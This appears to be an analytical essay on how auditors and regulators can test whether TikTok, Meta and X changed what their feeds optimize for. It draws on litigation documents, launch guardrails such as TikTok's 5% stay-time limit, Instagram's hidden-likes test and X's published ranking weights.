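| TikTok's screen-time tools | A description of the tools | About 1.5% of users had adopted screen-time breaks, and 0.7–1.8% sleep reminders |
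| TikTok use at night | Limits on push notifications to minors | 19% of users aged 13–15 and 25% of those aged 16–17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. |
| Parental supervision on Instagram | A description of the Family Center | 0.38% of young US users were enrolled in March 2025 |
| Instagram notifications at night | No focus on whether notifications extend use | 33% of teen sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. began with one |
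| Accounts that Instagram suggests to users | "Specialized tooling" to identify suspicious people | In three months of 2023, Instagram recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors |
| Instagram's "Not Interested" button | User controls as a safeguard | 0.029% of users pressed it between November 2023 and April 2024 |

Several of these are shares of a known group, so they show how many people a safeguard reached, but not always whether it worked. Between 77% and 91% of TikTok users had the daily screen-time reminder, which TikTok had made the default in 2023, but a user can have a reminder and ignore it. For break videos, TikTok had also measured how people responded, and 91% of users watched less than five seconds. It had also run A/B tests of its screen-time tools, under a rule that limited how much the tools could reduce screen time.

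The comparison shows that the companies could produce this kind of evidence, so an auditor needn't accept that a safeguard's effect is too hard to measure. It doesn't prove that either company misled the EU, because most of the internal figures describe US users and some predate the safeguards in the 2025 reports.

The released documents also contain more about harm than about what a product optimizes for. Plaintiffs suing Meta cite documents in which staff connect optimizing for engagement with a risk of addiction, a subject on which Meta's EU reports contain little. But Chapman and Steinberg found that the released documents had added little information about TikTok's recommendation system, which is where its optimization target would be.

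### Numbers without dates or populations

Some of the litigation figures are hard to use because nobody outside the company knows when staff produced them or whom they counted. One plaintiffs' expert cites a TikTok document in which 10 million people used the app for more than six hours a day. Chapman and Steinberg presume that these were US minors, but another expert puts the number of US minors who used TikTok for more than 3.5 hours a day at nearly 9 million. If that figure is correct, the 10 million can't all have been US minors, because everyone above six hours is also above 3.5.

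In the document, TikTok placed six hours a day at the 99th percentile, so 10 million people would be 1% of about a billion, which is roughly TikTok's user base worldwide. The 10 million therefore probably covers all ages and many countries. The 3.5-hour figure also has a problem, because if nearly 9 million is 13% of the US minors on TikTok, there must be almost 70 million of them, which is nearly every child in the country, including babies.

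The adoption figures for Instagram's parental controls are similarly unclear. Besides the 0.38% in the table, Chapman and Steinberg report a second figure for March 2025, that 0.0038% of Instagram users had adopted the controls. The second figure may count users of all ages. But 0.38% written as a decimal is 0.0038, so someone may have added a percent sign by mistake. Checking the original spreadsheet would quickly settle the question.

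### Regulators, hired auditors and researchers

The European Commission can ask a company for the records behind its report. Its case against TikTok drew on internal data and documents as well as the published assessments, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok had disregarded how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. If the experts quote TikTok's documents correctly, the company had figures on at least minors' night-time use. TikTok disputes the findings. It told Euronews (2026) that experts don't agree on one approach to screen time, so it offers tools that let people decide for themselves.

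In July the Commission reached a similar provisional finding on Instagram and Facebook. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which questions the legal basis for the Commission's approach, reports that the Commission wants Meta to make the platforms' recommendation systems "less engagement-oriented". That means changing what the systems optimize for, and the Commission can check compliance only if it has the ranking formula from before and after the change.

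The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that its risk assessment covered e-commerce in general and not the risks of its own service, such as whether its recommendations amplified illegal products. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, takes this as a sign that the Commission now expects evidence. Companies can still contest requests for data. In October 2026, Meta, TikTok and X were challenging requests from Ofcom, the UK regulator, for detailed figures on content moderation, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures*.

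The Act also requires a yearly independent audit. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the platform happy. The Act limits this somewhat, for example by banning fees that depend on the result, and auditors do sometimes give bad ratings to the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking ages across its site would push people to less safe alternatives.

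An honest audit can also leave out the question that matters. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), neither TikTok's first risk assessment nor the audit of it considered whether the screen-time tools worked. So who writes the auditor's questions matters as well as who pays, and the same is true for the auditor in Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states. In *How to Hold Social Media Platforms Accountable*, Costello, Almassian and colleagues (2024) propose that US states require independent audits and publish the results. These audits would compare the software's recommendations for different groups of users, which can expose a harmful feed but can't show what the company tuned the feed to increase.

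The Act lets researchers request data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. If a national regulator approves them, they can also request internal data to study risks and safeguards, which could in principle include the results of a company's own experiments. In October 2025 the Commission accused TikTok of not giving researchers proper access even to public data. TikTok told Lexology PRO that easing its data safeguards would put the Act "in direct tension" with the EU's privacy law. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules.

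### Discovery and its gaps

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, has produced most of what the public knows about how Meta and TikTok measure their users. The lawyers and their experts can read confidential files, but the public sees only what the parties quote or the court unseals.

Plaintiffs quote what helps them, and Meta says their choice of quotations gives a misleading picture of its work. Chapman and Steinberg accept that the released documents mostly support the plaintiffs' arguments, but note the defendants' complaint that they hadn't yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. Volichenko's cross-examination shows why the objection is fair. Meta's lawyer pointed out that two in a thousand teens still came to hundreds of thousands of people, and Volichenko agreed. Asked whether Meta's communication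 about the tool had been a sham, he said it was accurate and that he just thought the goal wasn't ambitious enough. Meta has also since made the reminder a default for under-18s, so his figures describe an older version of Instagram.

Companies also present evidence selectively, as Mosseri's 90% shows. An auditor should treat any excerpt as a lead and then get the whole document, the replies to it and the decision that followed. A dated experiment that the company used to make a decision is much stronger evidence than one employee's remark that a product is addictive, which is evidence of what that employee thought.

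A company may withhold some documents because attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. Volichenko testified that Instagram routinely put a privilege label on essentially anything it wouldn't want the public to see. He is one former employee, and The Next Web noted that Meta had not responded publicly. If he is right, searching for the label would turn up a lot of ordinary research. The label alone doesn't make a document privileged. The company normally has to list what it withholds in a privilege log, and the other side can ask the judge to inspect particular items. An auditor should look in the log for experiments, dashboards and launch reviews that no lawyer wrote or received. The tobacco case is a precedent, since Judge Kessler found that the cigarette companies had used improper privilege claims to hide research.

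### Ratings that companies volunteer for

The nonprofit Mental Health Coalition launched the Safe Online Standards in February 2026 to rate how well platforms protect the mental health of users aged 13 to 19. Companies including Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube agreed to take part. They submit documents on their policies, tools and features, and outside experts grade them in about two dozen areas. The best of the three ratings is "use carefully". *Big Tech Adopts Safety Standards Amid Teen Addiction Claims* (Valverde, 2026) reports that the experts also consider whether a design encourages compulsive use.

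A good rating is not evidence that a company changed what its product optimizes for, because the scheme, as publicly described, doesn't require companies to hand over experiments or ranking weights. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Under growing pressure, the biggest social networks agree to be rated* (2026) reports that a company can earn credit for a break feature whether it is voluntary or mandatory. Instagram's old opt-in reminder would have qualified, though hardly any teens used it. The ratings may still help parents compare apps, and they could push companies to make their tools easier to find.

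Dan Reidenberg, who led the work, said the tech industry didn't fund the standards. But the Coalition has long-standing ties to Meta and lists it as a "creative partner", according to Engadget's *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system*.

### What to request

A request should name each record and ask for every version from at least a year before the fix to the present, because a vague request for "documents about teen safety" will bring in thousands of slides and possibly none of the records that matter. Each number should come with its date, country, age group and denominator.

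| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Team goals, forecasts, and the criteria for bonuses and promotion | What did managers reward people for increasing? |
| Launch rules, with each guardrail metric and its limit | Which results could stop a change from reaching users? |
| Launch reviews for the fix, including the versions the company rejected | Did the company turn down a stronger fix, and why? |
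| The ranking formula, with its weights and a dated log of changes | Did the score that orders the feed change? |
| The training objective of each model that feeds the formula | What do the predictions in the score actually predict? |
| Full results of A/B tests and holdouts, split by age and by how heavily people use the product | Did the fix reduce the harm, and for whom? |
| For each tool, the number of users who could use it, turned it on, kept it on and dismissed it | How many people did the fix reach? |
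| Prevalence estimates, with the sampling method | Did users see less harmful content? |
| User surveys, with the exact questions and response rates | Did users report less harm? |
| Use by hour of day, and across accounts that belong to one person | Did users compensate or move to a second account? |
| The privilege log | What has the company held back, and is it really legal advice? |

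## Examine the rules by which the company approves changes

In a launch review, managers decide whether to release a tested change to all users. Of the records an auditor can request, those from launch reviews show most directly what a company will give up to make its product safer.

The team behind a change usually runs an A/B test for a few weeks to estimate its effect on each metric the company tracks, with a margin of error. For example, time spent might fall by 0.3%, give or take 0.2 percentage points, and reports of bullying by 4%, give or take 1 point. The team checks these figures against the launch rules and makes a recommendation. Managers then launch the change, send it back for more work or drop it.

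Many changes, such as making the app load faster, improve nearly every metric, so an auditor learns little from their approval. But when a safety fix reduces engagement, managers have to choose between safety and engagement, using estimates of both effects. Their choice is better evidence of what the product optimizes for than a mission statement, which a company can write without giving anything up. A standing rule on how much engagement the company will give up for a safety fix is better still, because it covers many fixes and the company sets it before anyone knows the results.

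The limit in our three-post example capped harm and let the company maximize engagement within that cap. A launch rule for safety tools can do the reverse, letting the team reduce harm as much as it likes provided that engagement falls by no more than a set amount. The company then puts engagement first and makes only the safety improvements that keep the drop within that amount.

### TikTok's 5% limit

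When a group of US states sued TikTok in October 2024, they blacked out the company's confidential documents in their complaints. Kentucky's redactions were faulty, and Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the complaint, but *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), a report for the broadcaster NPR, described the documents.

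TikTok has a tool that by default prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day. The company measured the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", not by how much less time teenagers spent on the app. One project manager said, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to help increase the number of daily users and keep them.

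TikTok also limited how much its screen-time tools could reduce time spent on the app. Plaintiffs cite a message in which its global head of research and development said the company could accept a 5% drop in "stay time" among groups such as minors and excessive users. According to Chapman and Steinberg, a senior product manager said that leadership wanted the tools tracked against this limit and a guardrail on user retention. An employee commenting on the tests gave a commercial reason, saying that TikTok could lose ad revenue if these users spent less time on the app. The Hawaii Attorney General (2025) alleges more broadly that TikTok strictly limits any change that could reduce stay time, including safety changes.

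The table shows what a 5% drop would mean for three levels of use that appear in TikTok's documents.

| User | Minutes a day | Largest allowed drop | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average teenager before the 60-minute prompt | 108.5 | 5.4 | 103.1 |
| Teenager at the 90th percentile | 242 | 12.1 | 229.9 |
| User at the 99th percentile | 360 | 18 | 342 |

The limit applies to a group's average, so one teenager could cut back by an hour if others cut back less. But a tool that stayed within the limit could not do much for heavy users as a group. TikTok staff had discussed outside research in which minors who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. The teenager at 242 minutes would have to cut 62 minutes, or 26%, to get down to three hours, about five times the limit.

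Under these rules, a tool could succeed by getting good press even if teenagers ignored it, but it would break the limit if it cut their use of the product by a fifth. One executive similarly called TikTok's break videos "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but not altogether effective.

TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek told NPR that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He said TikTok had voluntarily introduced default screen-time limits and other safety features.

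### Two different results for the same tools

In TikTok's tests of the 60-minute prompt, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. That 1.4% drop was a little over a quarter of what the limit allowed, so the limit can't explain why the tool did so little. The tool's stated aim is a better explanation. According to Kentucky's complaint, TikTok did not revisit the issue after the test.

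Dimitri Christakis, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, gives a much larger figure. According to Chapman and Steinberg, he found that the screen-time tools reduced minors' use in A/B tests by about 10 minutes a day on weekdays and 15 on weekends, an average of 11.4 minutes a day. For a teenager who started at 108.5 minutes a day, that would be a drop of 10.5%, or twice the limit.

The two results might describe different groups of users. For someone who spends 242 minutes a day on TikTok, a drop of 11.4 minutes is 4.7%, just inside the limit. If the heaviest tenth of teenagers cut back by 11.4 minutes and the rest by about 24 seconds, the average across all teenagers would fall by 1.5 minutes, as TikTok found. This explanation fits all the numbers, but Chapman and Steinberg describe the 11.4-minute drop as the effect on minors' use overall, which counts against it.

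The tests might also have covered different tools, or a stricter version of the same one. Or TikTok might have got the smaller figure by comparing use before and after the prompt, with no control group. If teenagers' use was rising by about 10 minutes a day for other reasons, a tool that reduced it by 11 or 12 minutes would appear to reduce it by only one or two.

The original test reports would settle this, since they should list the groups, versions and dates. The answer matters for judging both the limit and the tools. If TikTok launched a tool that reduced average use by 10%, it broke its own rule in favor of safety. If it weakened the tool to get back under 5%, the rule left the average teenager using the app about six minutes a day more than they would have with the stronger version.

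### Project Daisy

Instagram's best-known test of this kind was a 2019 project, called Daisy inside the company, that hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except the person who posted it. Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* recalls that Mosseri said at the time that the idea was to "depressurize" Instagram, particularly for young people.

Many of the details come from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, uses them to reconstruct the project. The company hoped to reduce stress over likes and stop people from comparing themselves unfavorably with others. Like TikTok, it also considered its reputation, and wanted to signal that it "cares about wellbeing".

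For six weeks from November 14, 2019, the company hid like counts for 12% of Instagram's monthly users around the world. It tracked revenue and use, and surveyed users before the change and again in the third and seventh weeks. It compared their answers with those of people who could still see the counts.

Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on 0.9% fewer of them. Time spent fell by 0.3% among all users. The drop among teens was too small to distinguish from chance, but teens gave 1.0% fewer likes and wrote 2.7% fewer comments.

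The surveys asked people to answer on a five-point scale. These are younger users' average answers in the seventh week:

| Question | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |

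Hiding the counts made young people care about likes and compare them a little less, but it didn't change how good they felt when looking at their feeds. The correlation for comparing likes was only 0.07, so whether someone could see the counts accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in their answers. In a larger survey in the spring of 2020, Daisy reduced negative social comparison by 2%. A few very anxious teenagers could still have benefited a lot, but these averages can't show whether they did.

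The disagreement over Daisy is partly about which of these results to count. In its complaint against Meta, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) emphasizes the effect on social comparison. It quotes staff who called Daisy "one of the clearest things" the company could do for wellbeing on Instagram, and notes that Meta's researchers treated less negative comparison as a measure of wellbeing in itself. The survey results support both this account and Mosseri's 2021 statement to reporters that hiding likes hadn't changed how people felt nearly as much as the company expected.

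### How hidden likes became an option

In March 2020, the internal team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram, but called the decision "a judgment call" because the research didn't strongly support it. The launch didn't happen. A later document gave two options, either launching Daisy with more research and some adjustments or blocking the launch because Daisy had missed commercial targets, including revenue. This document is the most useful one in the case for an auditor because it shows that revenue could stop a wellbeing feature from launching.

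According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, researchers recommended Daisy again in October 2020, and later that year Meta defunded the team that had run it. The state alleges that Meta held Daisy back because of time spent, long-term retention and "non-trivial revenue impacts". Abril (2021) reported in *Are you 'frenvious' on Instagram?* that by April 2021 the company was instead testing hidden likes as a choice for each user. In May it launched them as an opt-in setting.

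Staff had predicted that an opt-in setting would accomplish little. In August 2021 an internal document reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Hiding the counts by default would have kept them hidden for nearly fifty times as many people. But about 65% of people switched the counts back on. People usually leave defaults alone, so this is good evidence in Meta's favor that many users wanted to see likes.

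Meta explained in 2021 that users were divided. Bloomberg's *Instagram will let users hide likes. Follower counts are staying* reports that Mosseri said the tests had shown no major effect on mental health. Some people used Instagram more after hiding likes because they felt less pressure, while others used it less because they couldn't see what was popular. Neither Bloomberg's nor Platformer's account of what he told reporters mentions revenue.

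In court in 2026, the states presented evidence that Meta had estimated that hiding likes would reduce advertising revenue by 1%, and then declined to make hidden likes the default, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. The estimate matches the figure in the leaked test results. Meta has long maintained that the study was inconclusive, though its August 2026 settlement makes hidden likes the default for teens.

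The Facebook version complicates the states' account. The company tested it only in Australia and found no significant change in revenue, although ad clicks fell by 0.4%. The team still recommended against launching it, because likes weren't a top concern for Facebook users and hiding them did little to reduce that concern. A weak benefit was therefore enough to stop Daisy on Facebook and may have contributed to the decision on Instagram too. The Shorenstein paper objects that teens, who made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, had responded much as they did on Instagram.

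The company could also have hidden likes by default for teens alone. The 1% loss came from hiding them for users of all ages. If, for example, teens brought in a tenth of Instagram's revenue and reacted as other users did, that default would have cost about 0.1%. An auditor should ask whether anyone presented that option to the decision-makers.

### How much a ranking change may worsen safety

Safety fixes are a small share of what a company launches. Engineers make many more changes to increase engagement, and some of these make the product less safe. A guardrail on harm limits how much less safe they can make it.

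Plaintiffs suing Meta cite technical documentation that allowed changes to the ranking algorithm to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teens, but only 0.1% for the general population. Chapman and Steinberg conclude that, if the documentation is taken at face value, Meta tolerated a larger loss of safety for teens than for everyone else. The documents also show that bullying, self-injury and violent content were each more than twice as prevalent for teens as for the average user. If the percentages refer to prevalence, a 0.24% increase for teens, starting from a level twice as high, adds almost five times as much harmful content as a 0.1% increase does for the average user.

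The gap may have an innocent explanation. Engineers may have set each limit near the smallest change they could reliably detect, and a test measures teens less precisely because there are fewer of them. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so you would expect a limit 2.4 times as wide if teens made up about 17% of the people in the test. In the Daisy results, the margin of error on time spent was about twice as wide for teens as for everyone. This is only a guess about why Meta chose these numbers, but it is easy to check by asking staff how they set them.

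Even if the explanation is right, the limit could let through a lot of harm over time. If Meta launched 50 ranking changes and each used its full allowance, harm would rise by about 13% for teens and 5% for the general population, even though every launch complied with the rules. A company can prevent this by limiting the total increase for the year and measuring it with a holdout, or by including more teens in its tests so that it can apply a tighter limit.

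What Meta measured as "safety" also matters, as does whether managers could approve exceptions, but the one line that the plaintiffs quote doesn't make either clear. Meta's general complaint about selective quotation is partly justified here. The line does show that Meta had a guardrail on safety for teens, which an auditor should count in Meta's favor.

### Working out the price of safety

If a company follows a consistent rule, an auditor can estimate how much it values safety from the launches it accepted and rejected. Suppose the company launches a change whenever engagement minus weighted harm, E − *w*H, goes up. Even if the company never wrote *w* down, each decision limits what it could be. Here are four made-up launches, with *w* measured as the percentage of engagement the company would give up to reduce harm by 1%.

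| Launch | Engagement | Harm | Decision | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softer notifications | −0.1% | −1% | Accepted | *w* is at least 0.1 |
| Hidden popularity counts | −1.0% | −2% | Rejected | *w* is at most 0.5 |
| Longer autoplay | +0.3% | +1% | Accepted | *w* is at most 0.3 |
| More posts from strangers | +0.2% | +1% | Rejected | *w* is at least 0.2 |

When this company decides whether to approve a change, it gives safety a weight between 0.2 and 0.3. If it announces a safety overhaul but still accepts changes like longer autoplay, the weight remains at most 0.3, however many tools it has added. If it starts rejecting such changes, the weight has increased and the optimization target has changed.

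Daisy gives a rough real example. Meta declined to give up about 1% of Instagram's revenue for a 2% reduction in negative social comparison. If that was the trade it considered, it valued a 1% reduction at no more than 0.5% of revenue. That ceiling could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.95% given the margin of error on revenue, and the survey estimate adds further uncertainty. One launch is therefore far too little evidence for a useful estimate of how much revenue Meta would give up to reduce negative social comparison.

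Sometimes no single value of *w* fits all the decisions. A company that rejects any fix that lowers engagement by more than 5% could accept one that lowers engagement by 4% and harm by 1%, then reject one that lowers engagement by 6% and harm by 30%. The first decision implies that *w* is at least 4, and the second that it is at most 0.2. An auditor who finds this pattern should look for a written rule, because the company probably has a limit on lost engagement.

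### Where the estimate goes wrong

The calculation holds only if managers believed the estimates of harm, and they may not have. In 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, Meta's vice president of product design, proposed banning camera filters that imitate plastic surgery. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, staff prepared a document reporting that 21 independent experts generally agreed the filters were a cause for concern. Zuckerberg rejected the ban in April 2020, citing clear demand for the filters and saying he had seen no data that they were harmful. The state says that last claim is false. If he did doubt the harm, his decision reveals little about how much he would have given up to prevent it.

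Managers can have other reasons for a decision. Hiding likes made popular posts harder to find, which would count against Daisy even if it had caused no loss. A company can accept losses from a fix to keep regulators away, in which case the auditor has measured how much the company values avoiding regulation. And if managers expect a fix to keep users around for longer, the loss they accept in a six-week test is partly an investment. To allow for this, an auditor should use the long-run forecasts managers had at the time, as well as the test result.

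The biggest problem is usually selection bias in the launches the auditor sees. Plaintiffs' filings feature the safety fixes a company rejected and rarely those it accepted despite a tradeoff, so estimates based on them will tend to understate how much the company will give up for safety. For example, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts alleges that Meta tested changes that meaningfully reduced young users' exposure to harmful posts and dropped them because of "a clear engagement cost". An auditor would need to know the size of both effects to judge that decision, and would need to see the changes Meta kept to judge its usual practice.

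Company records can have the opposite bias, because employees stop proposing fixes that they expect managers to reject. After Daisy stalled, one Meta employee doubted that the company would make any broad change to improve wellbeing. If her colleagues agreed and stopped trying, later launch reviews would contain few rejections, and the company would look more willing to approve fixes than it was. An auditor should therefore ask for early proposals and abandoned tests too, and sample at random from all the records.

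### Every company uses guardrails

A company can reply that guardrail metrics are ordinary engineering practice. A sudden drop in time spent may mean that a change has broken the app, and a business that ignored revenue wouldn't last. By this argument, TikTok's 5% limit is a normal business constraint, like a budget. TikTok could add that a company unconcerned with reducing screen time would have allowed no loss, and that it allowed the loss for minors and excessive users, who needed the tools most.

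A company that limits how much a safety fix may reduce engagement is still protecting engagement, whatever its motives. An auditor asking what the product optimizes for doesn't need to prove bad faith, and the limit alone doesn't prove it. If a regulator treated every such limit as an admission of bad faith, companies would soon write fewer of them down.

Whether a guardrail is reasonable also depends on the purpose of the change. For a new font or a faster camera, a drop in time spent is a side effect that it makes sense to limit. A screen-time tool is supposed to reduce screen time, so the same guardrail limits how well the tool can work. Daisy falls in between, because Meta was trying to reduce social comparison and the lost revenue was a side effect. A revenue limit is easier to defend there, provided the company doesn't tell the public that it based the decision on wellbeing alone.

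An auditor should therefore compare the rules from before and after the fix, and check whether time spent is still a guardrail for tools meant to reduce it. If TikTok rewrote its rules to approve a screen-time tool for cutting heavy users' time by a quarter, it would have changed what it optimizes for, at least for those users. Adding a fourth reminder while keeping the 5% limit would not change what it optimizes for.

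## Read the ranking formula

A company can rewrite its launch rules and still show people the same posts in the same order. An auditor has to look at the ranking formula to find out whether the order changed. The formula combines predictions about a user into a score for each post and orders the posts by score.

Most companies keep their ranking formulas secret. But in August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published much of the code behind its For You feed, including the weights, so anyone can see how a large platform's formula works.

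### How X turns predictions into a score

When someone opens the For You feed, X's software collects a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others from a search for strangers' posts that the person seems likely to engage with. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code, a model called Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as the probability that the person will reply to it or report it. The post's score is the weighted sum of those predictions.

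Here is part of that sum for one post and one viewer. The predictions are invented, but the weights are X's, as given in the walkthrough and in Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

| Prediction | Weight | Predicted value | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.004% | −0.009 |
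| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 10 seconds | 0.040 |

Viewing time has by far the smallest weight but adds the most to the score, assuming the software doesn't rescale it before adding it. This is because the other predictions are small fractions, while viewing time is in whole seconds.

Many X users made the opposite mistake with the report weight. They divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X then added a note explaining that the weights multiply the probability that the viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who already have. Antipov adds that the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of the average probability of a like. So on average, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

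An auditor can't tell what a feed favors from the weights alone, because a term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its prediction varies among the competing posts. If every post has the same predicted viewing time, the viewing-time term doesn't affect their order, however large its weight.

X's software also adjusts the scores after adding them up. It reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score, cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a quarter, and reorders the top posts for variety. It picks 50 posts so that 35 are left to show after separate filters remove any that break the visibility rules.

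### What to compare before and after a fix

Comparing the old formula with the new one means comparing the parts that surround the weights too.

The formula can rank posts only by the outcomes the company predicts. If the company predicts only clicks, replies and viewing time, no choice of weights will make the feed optimize for sleep. A new prediction, such as whether a user will later say a post was worth their time, is a sign that the company has at least built the means to change what the feed optimizes for.

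The weights may depend on circumstances. X normally gives a predicted reply a weight of 5, but raises it to 20 for an original post when the author and viewer follow each other. The weights can also change without anyone editing the code. In the version X released in May 2026, the software looked up the weights in its settings as it ran, according to nisalrenuja (2026). The change log an auditor requests therefore has to cover the settings as well as the code.

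Training labels are the recorded events that a model learns to predict. Suppose a company rewards "quality comments" and its label counts any comment of at least ten words. If engineers lower the minimum to two words, the label's name and weight stay the same, but the feed now rewards a different kind of post. The auditor should ask for the exact rule that produced each label and, for labels based on surveys, the question and who received it.

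Filters matter both before and after scoring. If the first search picks a few thousand posts for their likely engagement, a wellbeing term in the score can only reorder those posts. Filters after scoring can reduce harm without any change to the formula. X's are stricter for strangers' posts, and according to the walkthrough, 26 checks no longer apply once a viewer follows the author. Such checks for teenagers would be an added feature, like the content filter in the three-post example.

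### A wellbeing term that changes nothing

Suppose a company asks some users whether posts were worth their time, trains a model to predict the answer, and adds the prediction to its score. The old score gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. Four posts are competing for the top of the feed:

| Post | Like | Reply | Worth my time | Old score | With weight 0.05 | With weight 0.5 |
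|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political row | 4% | 6% | 30% | 0.320 | 0.335 | 0.470 |
| Celebrity rumor | 10% | 3% | 40% | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.400 |
| Friend's news | 12% | 2% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.560 |
| Repair tutorial | 6% | 1% | 85% | 0.080 | 0.123 | 0.505 |

A weight of 0.05 raises every score without changing the order of the posts, but at 0.5 every post changes position, and the friend's news and the tutorial rise above the row and the rumor.

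Two posts trade places only if the new weight exceeds the gap between their old scores divided by the gap between their wellbeing predictions. For the rumor and the friend's news, that threshold is 0.04/0.40, or 0.1. Every other pair here needs a larger weight, so any weight below 0.1 leaves the feed unchanged. The harm penalty in the three-post example failed to reorder the feed for the same reason.

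At the smaller weight of 0.05, the tutorial still ranks last, even though the wellbeing term supplies more than a third of its score. The company could make that weight sound impressive by accurately reporting the term's share in a press release.

### The reranking test

To find out whether a term matters, remove it, rerank real sessions and count the positions that change. The steps are:

1. Draw a random sample of sessions, such as 10,000, with enough teenagers or other users at risk to analyze separately.
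2. For each session, get every candidate post and its predictions, including the posts that the software didn't show.
3. Run the scoring again with the term's weight set to zero and everything else unchanged, including the later adjustments and filters.
4. Count how many of the positions that users actually saw now hold a different post.
5. Compare the amount of harmful content near the top of the two versions.

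The auditor needs the candidate posts that nobody saw, because a term in the formula may affect the feed mainly by adding posts that would otherwise have been left out. Later stages can also undo a change in the scores, so the auditor should compare finished feeds.

A raw count is hard to interpret without a baseline. Routine retraining provides one, since retraining a model can move some posts even when the data stays the same. If removing the wellbeing term moves fewer posts than a routine retraining does, the term has very little effect on the ranking. Running the same test on the reply term would show how its effect compares.

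The last step is there because a term can move many posts without reducing harm, for example if it mostly swaps one cooking video with another.

Outside researchers have reranked social media feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method in which a language model labels the values each post expresses, and weights raise or lower posts according to the user's values. The resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. A term for something other than engagement can therefore reorder a feed if its weight is large enough. If a company's new term moves almost nothing, the company has probably chosen a small weight or a prediction that barely varies between posts.

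The test holds everything else constant, so it can't show how people respond to the new order or what the models learn from their responses. It can show that a term has no effect on what users see, but if the term does change the order of posts, it still takes an experiment to show whether the harm fell.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that he was giving Facebook's product teams a new goal. Instead of helping people find relevant content, they were to help people have more meaningful social interactions, and he expected time spent to fall as a result. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2021, from leaked internal documents, how the company counted such interactions:

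| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message, reshare or reply to an invitation | 30 |

The company also multiplied the points by a factor that depended on how close the two people were.

This was a real change of target, because the stated goal and the ranking both changed, and Facebook also came to use the new metric to decide what to launch. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed reducing the boost for posts that the software predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook had already done this for civic and health posts, after it reduced the spread of false content in tests. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but wouldn't launch it if there was a material tradeoff with meaningful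 social interactions.

But the new target was still engagement. Facebook had moved from rewarding mostly passive use to rewarding replies and reshares, and people reply to posts that make them angry as well as to friends' news. Internal researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. A Polish political party told Facebook that the new ranking had led the party to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. That figure is one party's estimate of its own conduct, and the party had an obvious interest in blaming Facebook.

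The company's motives are also in dispute. Facebook said the change would be good for people's wellbeing, citing research that passive scrolling was worse for them than talking to friends. The leaked documents show that it was also worried about a decline in comments and original posts during 2017. Both could have been reasons. A Facebook spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That fairly answers the claim that the formula caused polarization, but the researchers' narrower finding was about which posts the formula rewarded.

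The weight Facebook gave to the angry-face reaction is clearer evidence than the argument about the whole formula. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook had counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. After several cuts, the company set the angry face's weight to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

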